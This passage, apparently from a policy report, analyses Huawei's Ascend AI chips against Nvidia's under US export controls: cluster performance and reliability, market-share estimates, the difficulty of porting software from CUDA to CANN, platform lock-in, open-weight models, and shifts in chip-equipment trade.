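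Nvidia keeps its fastest connections inside one rack of 72 chips. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in its rack, even when all 72 are sending at once, but only about 100 gigabytes per second to chips in other racks. The connections inside the rack are copper, which carries a lot of data over a short distance. Xu said copper could join two cabinets at most, so Huawei uses optical fibre between cabinets. Fibre reaches much further, but its connections fail more often. Huawei claims to have made them 100 times more reliable by detecting a fault within about 100 nanoseconds and switching to another path, but it has not published figures from customers' data centres that would confirm this.

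Speed between chips also becomes less even as a system grows. Epoch AI reports that all the chips in CloudMatrix384 can send data at their full speed of 400 gigabytes per second at the same time. In a system of thousands, data travelling between distant chips has to share links that may be congested. Programmers can reduce the problem by keeping chips that exchange the most data close together, which works better for some models than others. 陈 (2026), in *一文看懂昇腾超节点*, cites a Huawei simulation of a cluster of 100,000 chips, in which communication could take more than 40 per cent of training time and the chips often achieved less than 30 per cent of their theoretical speed. Huawei used these figures to argue for supernodes, but they give little evidence of how well its product solves the problem.

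The systems have turned out smaller than Huawei planned. In 2025 Xu announced an Atlas 950 SuperPoD with 8,192 chips and an Atlas 960 with 15,488. According to 中評社's *華為發布新一代AI算力基礎設施*, the 950 generation links at most 1,024 chips and the 960 at most 4,096. In the Atlas 950 that Xu announced, a fifth of the cabinets would contain only communications equipment.

Larger clusters also fail more often. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 Nvidia chips, the work stopped 419 times in 54 days (陶, 2026, *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*). That is only one interruption for every five or six years of a single chip's operation, but the cluster stopped about every three hours. A cluster of 87,000 chips with the same failure rate per chip would stop every 34 minutes. If each stop meant ten minutes of lost work and restarting, the smaller cluster would lose about 5 per cent of its time and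 the larger one nearly 30 per cent. Engineers can reduce the loss by saving progress more often and keeping spare chips ready, but both use resources that could have gone into training.

### An Ascend cabinet and an Nvidia rack

Roughly 87,000 Ascend 950DT chips would match 16,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips in 8-bit arithmetic. The table compares one cabinet of Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD with one Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second. In the Nvidia column, the figures for 4-bit arithmetic, memory and memory bandwidth come from Nvidia, and those for 8-bit arithmetic and power are SemiAnalysis' per-chip figures multiplied by 72.

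| | Ascend cabinet | Nvidia rack | Nvidia ÷ Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 64 | 72 | 1.1 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, petaflops | 58.8 | 360 | 6.1 |
| 4-bit arithmetic, petaflops | 114.1 | 1,080 | 9.5 |
| Accelerator memory, terabytes | 6.1 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 256 | 576 | 2.3 |
| Power, kilowatts | 100 | 153 | 1.5 |
| 8-bit petaflops per kilowatt | 0.59 | 2.36 | 4.0 |
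| 4-bit petaflops per kilowatt | 1.14 | 7.08 | 6.2 |

Per watt, Nvidia's rack therefore does about four times as much 8-bit arithmetic as Huawei's cabinet and about six times as much 4-bit arithmetic. These ratios are approximate because the two power figures measure different things. Huawei's 100 kilowatts is the most the cabinet's power supply can deliver. If the cabinet normally draws three-quarters of that, the 8-bit ratio falls from four to three. Nvidia's figure includes an allowance for equipment beyond the chips, while Huawei's leaves out any separate communications cabinets. Nvidia also lists 720 petaflops for 8-bit arithmetic, twice the figure in the table, which would raise the 8-bit ratio from four to eight.

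Huawei's product also falls short of its roadmap. Xu promised one petaflop of 8-bit arithmetic and 144 gigabytes of memory per 950DT. Each chip provides 0.92 petaflops and 96 gigabytes in the SuperPoD cabinet, and about 0.8 petaflops in Huawei's smaller eight-chip server. The HBM shortage probably explains the reduced memory.

A whole SuperPoD, with 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, still offers about 2.6 times the 8-bit arithmetic of a single Nvidia rack and seven times its memory bandwidth, while using perhaps ten times the power. Headlines that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia are usually based on this kind of comparison, but a buyer who wanted more computing power from Nvidia would buy more racks.

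Chips account for more of the extra cost than electricity does. To match one Nvidia rack in 8-bit arithmetic, a Chinese data centre needs about six Ascend cabinets, containing 392 chips. The cabinets would use roughly 460 kilowatts more than the rack, adding about $320,000 a year to the electricity bill at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's chip. At those prices, the Ascend chips cost $7.8 million and the Nvidia chips $2.9 million, a difference equal to the cost of 15 years of the extra electricity. A government that wants domestic computing power can pay for both, but it cannot quickly buy the fab capacity and HBM for five or six chips in place of every one from Nvidia.

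### What the market shares measure

The most quoted market shares from late 2026 come from a report by IDC, a market research company, which Reuters saw in October. The report gave Nvidia 34 per cent of the data-centre AI chips shipped in China from January to June 2026, and Huawei 28 per cent. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei 572,000, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). T-Head had 7 per cent, Cambricon 5, Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Later reports, such as one by the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, repeated the leading shares without saying which months they covered, which makes them look like year-end figures.

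The other widely quoted number is a forecast by TrendForce, also a market research company, that Chinese suppliers would take half of the market for high-end AI chips in 2026. *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025) made the forecast in December 2025, soon after Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, and assumed that imported chips such as the H200 would take nearly 30 per cent. Few of those imports arrived. By August 2026, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) put the domestic share for the year at nearly 90 per cent.

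| Publisher | Period | What it counts | Foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 2025 | All AI accelerators, units | Nvidia 55% | 41% |
| IDC | January–June 2026 | All AI accelerators, units | Nvidia 34% | Huawei 28%, next four 19% |
| TrendForce, December 2025 | 2026, forecast | High-end AI chips | Nearly 30% | About 50% |
| TrendForce, August 2026 | 2026, forecast | High-end AI chips | About 10% | Nearly 90% |
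| Bernstein | 2026, forecast | AI chips | Nvidia 8% | Huawei over 50% |

IDC's high figure for Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is hard to reconcile with what Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May, which was that the share was zero. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether it included smuggled ones, but it probably counted many weaker chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* gives IDC's total for 2025 as 2.2 million Nvidia cards in China, while Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips worldwide that year. If both had counted the same products, China would have received about half of Nvidia's AI chips while under export controls.

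Both governments' decisions also affect these shares. Chinese companies need Beijing's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. China plans to spend about two trillion yuan on data centres over five years, with domestic companies supplying at least 80 per cent of the core technology, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TrendForce. So Beijing's policy explains part of Nvidia's lost share, though Beijing might have been slower to refuse American chips if Washington had never threatened to withhold them.

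### Why a rising share can mean less computing power

A domestic supplier's share rises if it sells more or if foreign suppliers sell less. TrendForce's two forecasts separate these effects. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports that the Chinese share was 45 per cent in 2025 and that TrendForce expects Chinese shipments to grow by more than 83 per cent in 2026. For comparison, the whole high-end market in 2025 is set at 100, and all the percentages are assumed to refer to units.

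| | 2025 | 2026, December forecast | 2026, August forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese suppliers | 45 | 80 | 82 |
| Everyone else | 55 | 80 | 9 |
| Whole market | 100 | 160 | 91 |

The forecast for Chinese production hardly changed between December and August. The projected Chinese share rose from half to nine-tenths almost entirely because the expected imports disappeared, and the projection for the market changed from 60 per cent growth to a decline of about 9 per cent. If TrendForce is right, Chinese companies will nearly double their output in 2026 while their customers receive fewer high-end chips than the year before.

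IDC's broader count implies that total shipments grew by only about 5 per cent in the first half of 2026. Shipments of graphics processors, the type most used for training, fell by 26 per cent, while shipments of other accelerators rose by nearly 80 per cent. The total gives every chip equal weight, whatever its computing power. Nvidia's 678,000 chips would supply as much arithmetic as about 100,000 H100s if they were all H20s, or as 1.7 million H100s if they were all smuggled Blackwell Ultras.

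Epoch AI avoids this problem by converting each chip into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total processing performance. It estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips, equal to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and at most 6 per cent within Epoch AI's uncertainty range. The real gap may be wider because Nvidia's more mature software gets more computing out of each chip.

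Those figures cover only two companies, and comparing the two countries requires rougher assumptions. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research and news company, expects Huawei to hold more than half of the domestic market, so all Chinese suppliers together probably add no more than 1.8 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If Nvidia continues to ship chips to China at the rate IDC reported, its shipments would add 0.2 million if they are H20s or 1.4 million if they are H200s. China's total would then be between 2 and 3.2 million. If half of Nvidia's output goes to American data centres, the United States adds 11.5 million. On these assumptions, the United States is adding computing power about four to six times as fast as China. Counting smuggled Blackwell chips and computing power rented abroad would narrow the gap, while counting Google's and Amazon's own chips would widen it.

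These figures cover one year's additions, whereas AI developers use all the chips installed so far. The two amounts are closely related because output has grown so quickly that recent chips supply most of the computing power in use.

Huawei's next chips may not add much to the total computing power it supplies. The company has brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and plans for the 960 series to have twice the computing power of the 950. But Xu said the series would also have twice the memory. If HBM limits production, Huawei can make only half as many of these chips, and the total computing power stays the same. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028 if it relies on Chinese HBM. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than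 a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

Huawei's sales plans suggest that it cannot meet demand for its AI chips. Christophe Batiard, its chief technology officer for Europe, told Lupa.cz that the company had no current plans to sell them there because it had to serve China first. Huawei does plan to sell some computing power abroad through the cloud. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives 30 November as the launch date for global markets.

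### Which models are trained on Chinese chips?

Switching to new hardware is much easier for running a finished model than for training one. A data centre can divide its users among many separate groups of chips, so a failure affects only a few users. In training, thousands of chips work on one task for weeks and must keep exchanging results. A single failure can stop them all, and a small numerical error in the software can spoil the model without anyone noticing for days.

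Ascend chips are also well suited to running models. A model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer one piece at a time, which depends more on memory bandwidth. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, Huawei's Ascend 950DT offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei also sells a cheaper version for processing prompts, the 950PR, which uses less scarce memory.

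DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Tao notes that vLLM Ascend, an open-source program for running models on Huawei's chips, lists support for DeepSeek's later V4-Pro model on several Ascend systems, but this does not show which chips DeepSeek used to train it. HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors*, an automated summary of a Straits Times article, says that DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips. If DeepSeek finishes one that competes with the best Chinese models, that would be strong evidence that Huawei has fixed the problems that stopped R2's training.

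The evidence for Alibaba is a statement by its chief executive, Eddie Wu, that the company was training its next Qwen models on its own chips. Wu knows more about this directly than any outside analyst, but he also has a commercial interest in promoting the chips. The summary that reports his statement does not give the share of training done on them. A company could make the same statement if it did the long first stage of training on Nvidia hardware and only the shorter later stages on its own chips.

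The evidence on Zhipu (now Z.ai) is less specific. HeadTopics lists it with DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the laboratories that are quickly adopting domestic chips, but they may be using the chips only to run models. 經濟通's *華為昇騰950超節點真機首亮相* (2026) reports a broader claim by Huawei that its 384-chip system is the only Chinese supernode to have trained a state-of-the-art model. The claim does not identify the model, so outsiders cannot compare it with others.

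Chinese laboratories can run leading Chinese models on domestic chips, and some are probably training models on them. It is much less certain that any has trained a model near the world frontier entirely without Nvidia chips.

### Does shortage slow Chinese laboratories or make them more efficient?

A shortage of chips probably pushes Chinese laboratories to use them more efficiently. A laboratory with plenty of chips can solve a problem by using more of them, while one that is short of them has to rewrite its software. DeepSeek's work on the H800 may be an example. Epoch AI also thinks that scarcity gives Chinese laboratories a strong reason to adapt their programs closely to the hardware.

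Better use of the hardware can add only a limited amount of computing power. If chips in a large cluster do 30 per cent of the arithmetic they are capable of, a laboratory that raises this to 45 per cent gets 1.5 times as much computing from the same chips. Perfect use would give 3.3 times as much, which is still less than the American advantage of four to six times in new computing power. Better algorithms have no such limit, but, as Amodei argued, American companies can use them too.

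Chinese laboratories' purchases suggest that the chip shortage hurts them on balance. Epoch AI observes that they still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. If scarcity helped more than it hurt, they could choose to buy fewer chips. Moving to domestic hardware also takes up engineers' time, and DeepSeek's failed training runs for R2 delayed the model without producing anything users could see.

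Assessments of China's ability to close the gap with American models became more pessimistic in November 2026. Chinese laboratories had been catching up quickly, but according to Tao, CNBC reported on 29 November that the gap could widen through 2027. CNBC attributed this to tighter access to Nvidia chips and American efforts to limit distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst whom Tao interviewed for the state-run Global Times, agreed that the gap could last for quite some time and pointed to the cost of large training clusters. These forecasts were made within two weeks of the new rule on remote access, too early to measure its effect on models.

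The shortage affects some companies much more than others. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, described the effect on training large models as acute. Jia Zijian, who runs a company that builds educational software with AI, thought that application developers had hardly noticed, because most of them do not train their own models. Xiang expected China to match or beat the United States at making useful AI cheap. The evidence from late 2026 suggests that the controls are delaying the most capable Chinese models to some extent, but they do much less to stop Chinese companies from using existing models.

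## Software, models and developers on a second platform

A Chinese company that replaces Nvidia chips with Huawei's also has to adapt its software, most of which its programmers wrote for Nvidia's chips. Whether it would later switch back depends on how much adapting the software costs and how many other companies have also moved to Huawei.

### What CUDA and CANN do

Developers usually write AI models in a framework, a software library of ready-made operations on large arrays of numbers. The most popular framework is PyTorch. For each operation, PyTorch calls a kernel, a small program written for one kind of chip. CUDA is Nvidia's software for writing and running kernels. It includes a compiler that turns code into instructions for the chip, a runtime that manages memory and starts each kernel, and libraries of kernels that Nvidia's engineers have tuned.

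Huawei's CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) has its own compiler, runtime and communications library, and *Ascend to Science* (2026) compares it to Nvidia's CUDA Toolkit. MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, competes with PyTorch rather than CUDA. Developers who prefer PyTorch can keep using it by installing torch_npu, an adapter that passes PyTorch's operations to CANN's kernels.

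| Task | On Nvidia chips | On Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the model | PyTorch | PyTorch with torch_npu, or MindSpore |
| Running the model for many users | vLLM | vLLM with the vLLM-Ascend plug-in |
| Writing kernels | CUDA | Ascend C, part of CANN |
| Moving data between chips | NCCL | HCCL, part of CANN |

### What porting a model involves

A standard model may need little new code, because CANN already has kernels for common operations. A model with a new design needs new kernels, which programmers write differently for Nvidia and Ascend chips. To add two long lists of numbers in CUDA, a programmer describes the work of one thread, which adds one pair, and the chip schedules thousands of threads. In Ascend C, the programmer cuts the lists into tiles that fit a small buffer on the chip, then writes code to copy each tile in, add the numbers and copy the result out.

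The three stages should overlap, so that the chip copies one tile while it works on another. If each stage takes a microsecond, 1,000 tiles take 3,000 microseconds one after another, but only 1,002 with perfect overlap. *AscendCraft* (2026) describes this method and says writing fast, correct kernels requires deep knowledge of the hardware. Fast CUDA kernels also need careful use of memory, but CUDA programmers can start from many published examples. *AgenticCANN* (2026), which covers AI systems that write kernels, calls public Ascend C code extremely scarce. It says the main difficulty on Ascend is getting a kernel to compile, while on CUDA it is making the kernel faster.

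Each new family of models also brings operations that someone has to rewrite for Ascend, as Gao, Pan and Su (2026) note in *CANN Bench*, a benchmark with a corresponding author at Huawei. They think the number of these operations is growing faster than people can write kernels for them by hand.

Engineers then must check that the ported model gives the right results. Small differences are normal, because chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order. In standard 16-bit arithmetic, adding 2,048, 1 and 1 in that order gives 2,048, but adding the two ones first gives 2,050. Engineers therefore compare each layer's output with that of a trusted version of the model and look for differences too large to come from rounding.

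In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) describes moving two versions of a DeepSeek model, one of which could also read images, to a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. The move required 12 changes to the source code of vLLM-Ascend. One bug merged separate streams of data as they passed between groups of chips, so the model kept running but produced wrong output. Other bugs appeared only with the first real request, after the system had started normally.

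Under sustained load, some kernels accessed nonexistent memory addresses, and the service crashed. The error codes did not show the cause, so Yu ran a separate program to check the service every 30 seconds and restart it after a failure. The text version handled about four streams of requests well, but its total output fell at six.

Both versions eventually worked, and the one that read images matched or beat its reference scores on two standard tests. The study covers a single server and one series of vLLM-Ascend releases, and Yu's models relied on features that Huawei's software supported poorly. It did not measure how much work the same models would have needed on Nvidia chips. Even so, its findings are hard to reconcile with those of *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, which calls porting "almost friction-free". That description may fit a common model for which Huawei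 has already written and tested the kernels.

Bugs are much harder to trace in training because one wrong number soon spreads to thousands of chips.

### Huawei's effort to open CANN

In August 2025 Huawei said it would publish CANN's source code, according to China Daily's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025). Nvidia keeps CUDA closed. Huawei promised to release all of CANN's operators (ready-made kernels) by late September and core components such as Ascend C in December. According to The Digital Insider's *Huawei details open-source AI development roadmap at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025), the commitment covered software for the existing 910B and 910C chips, and Huawei planned to open the compiler's interfaces but keep some of the technology proprietary. These plans don't show what Huawei actually released.

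Open code helps because users can repair it. Yu could fix the vLLM-Ascend plug-in, but could not trace the crashes inside compiled kernels. PyTorch support was also incomplete in the version Yu used. On Nvidia chips, a PyTorch compiler called TorchInductor can generate new kernels automatically. It did not work with vLLM-Ascend, so operations without a ready-made kernel ran in a slower mode.

Yu had to pin every part of the system to a particular version because an update could change the results without warning, so each upgrade requires more patching and testing. The initial port is a switching cost, but this repeated work is better understood as lower platform quality.

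### A model of lock-in

A simple model shows how a temporary ban can have a lasting effect. Suppose that a platform is worth its quality plus 8 times its share of users, and that changing platforms costs 2. The old platform has a quality of 10 and the new one a quality of 6. Let *s* be the new platform's share. A user of the old platform moves to the new one if:

6 + 8*s* − 2 > 10 + 8(1 − *s*), which means *s* > 87.5%

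A user of the new platform returns to the old one if:

10 + 8(1 − *s*) − 2 > 6 + 8*s*, which means *s* < 62.5%

Without a ban, nobody moves to the new platform, because its share starts near zero. If a ban forces the share above 87.5 per cent, the remaining users switch by choice, and none return when the ban ends. If the ban brings the share to 70 per cent, users stay where they are. At 60 per cent, some users return after the ban, and each one who leaves gives the others more reason to leave.

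Lock-in can hold even when it makes everyone worse off. Each user gets a payoff of 14 when all are on the new platform. A user who returned alone would get 8 after paying to switch, but if all returned together, each would get 16. A few large companies could break the lock-in by agreeing to move together, and a government that wanted to preserve it could discourage them.

The new platform may also improve during the ban, as the learning curve suggests. If its quality rises from 6 to 8, users return to the original platform only when the new platform's share is below 50 per cent.

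### Portable software and users of both platforms

A portable framework reduces the switching cost, because developers can keep most of their code. If the switching cost falls from 2 to 0.5, users move to the new platform when its share passes about 78 per cent and return when it drops below about 72 per cent. This makes a ban easier to reverse, but it also makes it easier for Huawei to win customers. Compilers that work for several chips, and AI systems that write kernels, have both effects too.

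Shared software also weakens the network effect. Suppose 7 of the 8 points come from tutorials, tools and code that work on both platforms, and only 1 depends on the platform's own share. Everyone then returns to the old platform when the ban ends, even if the new platform's share has reached 100 per cent, because the old platform's higher quality outweighs the cost of moving.

Companies that use both platforms have already done most of the work needed to switch between them. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that leading Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek still train their models largely on Nvidia chips but increasingly run them on domestic ones. Such a laboratory can place its next order with either supplier, so it is not locked in to Huawei, but a threat to cut off Nvidia's chips would worry it less than before.

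CANN has fewer users than the Chinese share of the chip market suggests, because Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers have their own software and only Huawei's part of that share runs on CANN. A company that depends on Chinese contractors and Chinese-language support benefits from each Chinese user of CANN. A researcher who builds on code published around the world benefits more from CUDA, which would still have a very large following if every Chinese user left. Lock-in to CANN is therefore probably stronger for ordinary Chinese businesses than for research laboratories.

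### Do open-weight models spread the second platform?

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, so that others can download and run the models. Running a Chinese open-weight model does not require Chinese hardware. A company in Brazil can run a DeepSeek model on Nvidia chips, probably with less trouble than on Huawei's.

Open weights help Huawei less directly. The best American models are mostly closed, so a buyer of Ascend chips cannot install them, but the buyer can download good Chinese models instead. If a model's developer also publishes code that runs well on Ascend, each new user has less porting to do.

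Huawei released the weights of openPangu-2.0-Pro, a 505-billion-parameter model, along with the code to run it and a technical report, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). Huawei says it did all of the pretraining, the long first stage of training, on Ascend 910B chips. Nobody has independently confirmed this, but others can at least test how the published model runs.

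Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a link between US policy and Chinese interest in open models. They counted how often developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, forked AI projects (copied them into their own accounts) in the weeks around four US policy announcements between 2022 and 2024. Three of the announcements were export controls and the fourth was the CHIPS and Science Act. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among developers they classed as Chinese, or about one extra fork for every seven projects, and by 0.012 per project among those they classed as American.

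The classification is crude because it relies on the time of day. Jin and colleagues counted activity up to the hour beginning at 17:00 as Chinese and everything later as American. If those are UTC times, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group also includes activity from the European working day and the New York morning. Other events may have affected the counts. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of that month's export controls. A comparison with unrelated projects accounts for general changes in GitHub activity, but not for a sudden rise in interest in AI. The study reports an association and does not show that the controls caused the rise.

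It also measures interest in open AI generally, not loyalty to a Chinese platform. Chinese developers copied American open models extensively, and researchers in both countries mentioned Chinese open models at similar rates. The evidence is mixed on which models developers prefer to build on. In one comparison of two small models, Jin and colleagues found 207 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen and 55 of Meta's Llama. In a comparison of somewhat larger models, Llama had 287 and Qwen had 33.

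US patents almost never mentioned Qwen or DeepSeek, though they often named American models. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance rules discourage companies from disclosing their use of Chinese models. Publication delays may explain part of the gap, since US patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing and DeepSeek became widely known only in early 2025.

Castro (2026) goes further in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, arguing that each customer forced off American platforms helps pay for a rival one. He writes that new Chinese models had more downloads than those of any other country in the year after DeepSeek released R1. Castro leads ITIF, which has corporate supporters. The downloads show that Chinese models are popular abroad, but his argument about paying for a rival applies mainly to chips, because a foreign company that downloads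 Qwen for free and runs it on Nvidia hardware pays Nvidia.

Beijing may now restrict this channel itself. On 16 October 2026 it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including model weights, chip designs and computing clusters. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would need an export licence if it had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train or ranked among the world's leading models. Only four Chinese models had reached the parameter threshold, and none was thought to have reached the training threshold. Companies had to start registering such exports at once, before the rules were final.

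The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises automatic licences for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that online access to a model would not need a licence, but installing it on servers abroad would. The rules may add little more than paperwork in practice, but a foreign company that builds on Chinese models now has to consider whether Beijing will allow the next version to be exported, much as Chinese companies have had to worry about access to American chips.

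### Competition in other countries

Huawei has looked for customers for its chips in several regions, but these efforts are mostly plans and discussions, not large sales. Malaysia was considering the Ascend 910C for a government AI project worth about $494 million but had not announced a supplier by September (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). The Straits Times also mentions Egypt as a possible market, and *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reports similar interest in Latin America.

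Huawei's main obstacle is supply. Eric Xu said in September that the company lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand and would not expand fully abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei sends limited quantities to a few countries with especially strong demand. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in one data centre, about a tenth of the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

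Huawei could still supply a few prominent projects. At $20,000 a chip, Malaysia's entire budget would buy about 25,000 Ascends, less than 2 per cent of the year's output. A government project of that size would not create a network of users comparable to Nvidia's, but it could train local engineers to use CANN, which might matter later if Huawei had more chips to sell.

The United States is trying to win these markets by selling complete systems. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department now calls the American SI Exports Program, for "super intelligence". One of its stated goals is to make other countries less dependent on AI from foreign adversaries, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Each package combines hardware, data systems, models, security and applications for a particular industry.

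The department received 78 applications and in November 2026 approved 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms. Approval brings government support but no contract, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that the support includes faster handling of export licences and priority access to federal finance. The programme was due to open on 30 November to groups formed for a single deal, which do not have to offer every layer.

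On 16 November, the department announced the 33 groups and released the new licence rule for chips sent to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries. The rule exempts American companies, so an American cloud company can build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. This puts American suppliers at a disadvantage when a government wants to own its computers. Malaysia's project, for example, is meant to keep national data under domestic control. But Huawei's customers face a legal risk too. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, notes that Washington had warned about the chips Malaysia was considering.

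Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme should serve foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would have made anyway. Large Gulf purchases illustrate the difficulty, such as the Qatar deal, which covers chips worth tens of billions of dollars (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). At $20,000 each, even $20 billion would buy a million of Huawei's Ascend chips, two-thirds of its annual output. Huawei could not realistically have filled such an order, so government support probably makes more difference to smaller buyers with a real choice of supplier.

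Competition between the two governments could also be wasteful. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) models two countries that support their own companies in a market with network effects. When one government subsidises research, the other gains a reason to do the same. Both countries are better off only if the network effects are strong and the products are not close substitutes. Nvidia and Huawei systems are fairly close substitutes for a buyer who wants to run an open-weight model. However, governments and companies in the paper's model choose only once, so it leaves out the lock-in that might make an early sale valuable.

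### Layers that both sides still share

The split is clearest in the software closest to the chip. Ascend and Nvidia have separate kernels, compilers and communications software, and a programmer who has mastered one set has to learn much of the other from scratch.

Both platforms still use PyTorch. The Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* lists Huawei and Cambricon on the programme of an official PyTorch conference, where Cambricon's talk was about making PyTorch independent of any one chip. Chinese chip designers have a strong reason to support PyTorch, since each would struggle to attract developers to its own framework. Both platforms also use vLLM, although its Ascend version is a separate plug-in that has to be updated as vLLM changes. US export rules generally do not cover published open-source code, so the two platforms can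 keep sharing this software while the trade in chips is restricted.

Open model weights and published research also cross the border in both directions, but the sites that host them are beginning to divide. In October 2025 a Chinese foundation, working with Alibaba Cloud and others, launched a new version of AtomGit, a site that combines code, models and access to Chinese chips, according to Pandaily's *New AI Community Launches with Full Support for Domestic GPUs and NPUs* (2025). Huawei distributes openPangu-2.0-Pro through GitCode, which is also Chinese. If Chinese developers begin to publish their Ascend code only on such sites, foreign programmers will see less of it, and Huawei will find it harder to build a following abroad.

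## How supply chains move around the controls

A Chinese company that cannot buy an American product can buy from a supplier in a country with looser rules, or from a foreign manufacturer that has removed the American parts from its product. If it needs computing power, it can rent chips in a data centre abroad. All three options weaken the controls, but they also slow domestic substitution because the company keeps using foreign technology.

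### Chinese fabs turn to European and Japanese toolmakers

Two months after the country-wide rules of October 2022, Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* warned that Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASM International could build substitutes for the restricted American machines within months. It added that Chinese fabs might have the substitutes as early as 2023 unless the Japanese and Dutch governments imposed similar controls.

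In *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre measured how trade responded to the controls. Their monthly data cover exports from the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia from January 2017 to August 2024. Of the 32 product codes, 17 are for chipmaking equipment, 13 for chips and other finished components, and 2 for wafers. Four rounds of US rules, from June 2020 to November 2023, covered 5 of the equipment codes and 11 of the chip codes. The study leaves out Entity List decisions.

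To isolate the effect of the rules, Bonnet and colleagues compared controlled products with uncontrolled ones, sales to China with sales elsewhere, and the months before each rule with the months after. Suppose a country's sales to China rise by 80 per cent for a controlled machine and by 20 per cent for uncontrolled products. Sales of the machine have then risen by a factor of 1.8/1.2, or 1.5, relative to uncontrolled products. If they have also risen by 10 per cent relative to uncontrolled products in the rest of the world, the estimated effect of the rule is a factor of 1.5/1.1, a rise of about 36 per cent.

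Because the rules took effect at different times, another analysis compared each newly controlled product with products not yet controlled and tracked the difference between them month by month.

| Exporter | Change in equipment exports to China | Change in chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No clear change | −21.6% |
| European Union | +139% | No clear change |
| Japan | +65% | −16% |
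| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| South Korea | No clear change | No clear change |
| Malaysia | No clear change | No clear change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |
| All except the United States | +66.2% | No clear change |

The rise of 66.2 per cent was worth about $11.45 billion a year, which implies earlier sales of about $17 billion. The rise was small at first, grew much larger after about eight months and then persisted. The October 2022 rules account for a rise of 28 per cent, and the November 2023 rules for a rise of 74 per cent. The fall in American chip exports is less certain, since the margin of error runs from almost no change to a fall of nearly 40 per cent.

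American equipment exports did not clearly fall, so Chinese fabs mostly bought European and Japanese machines in addition to American ones. This agrees with Allen's finding that the largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere until 2024. The product codes are too broad to show whether a company that cannot sell its best etching machine is selling an older one instead. American toolmakers still lost market share in China because their rivals' sales grew much faster.

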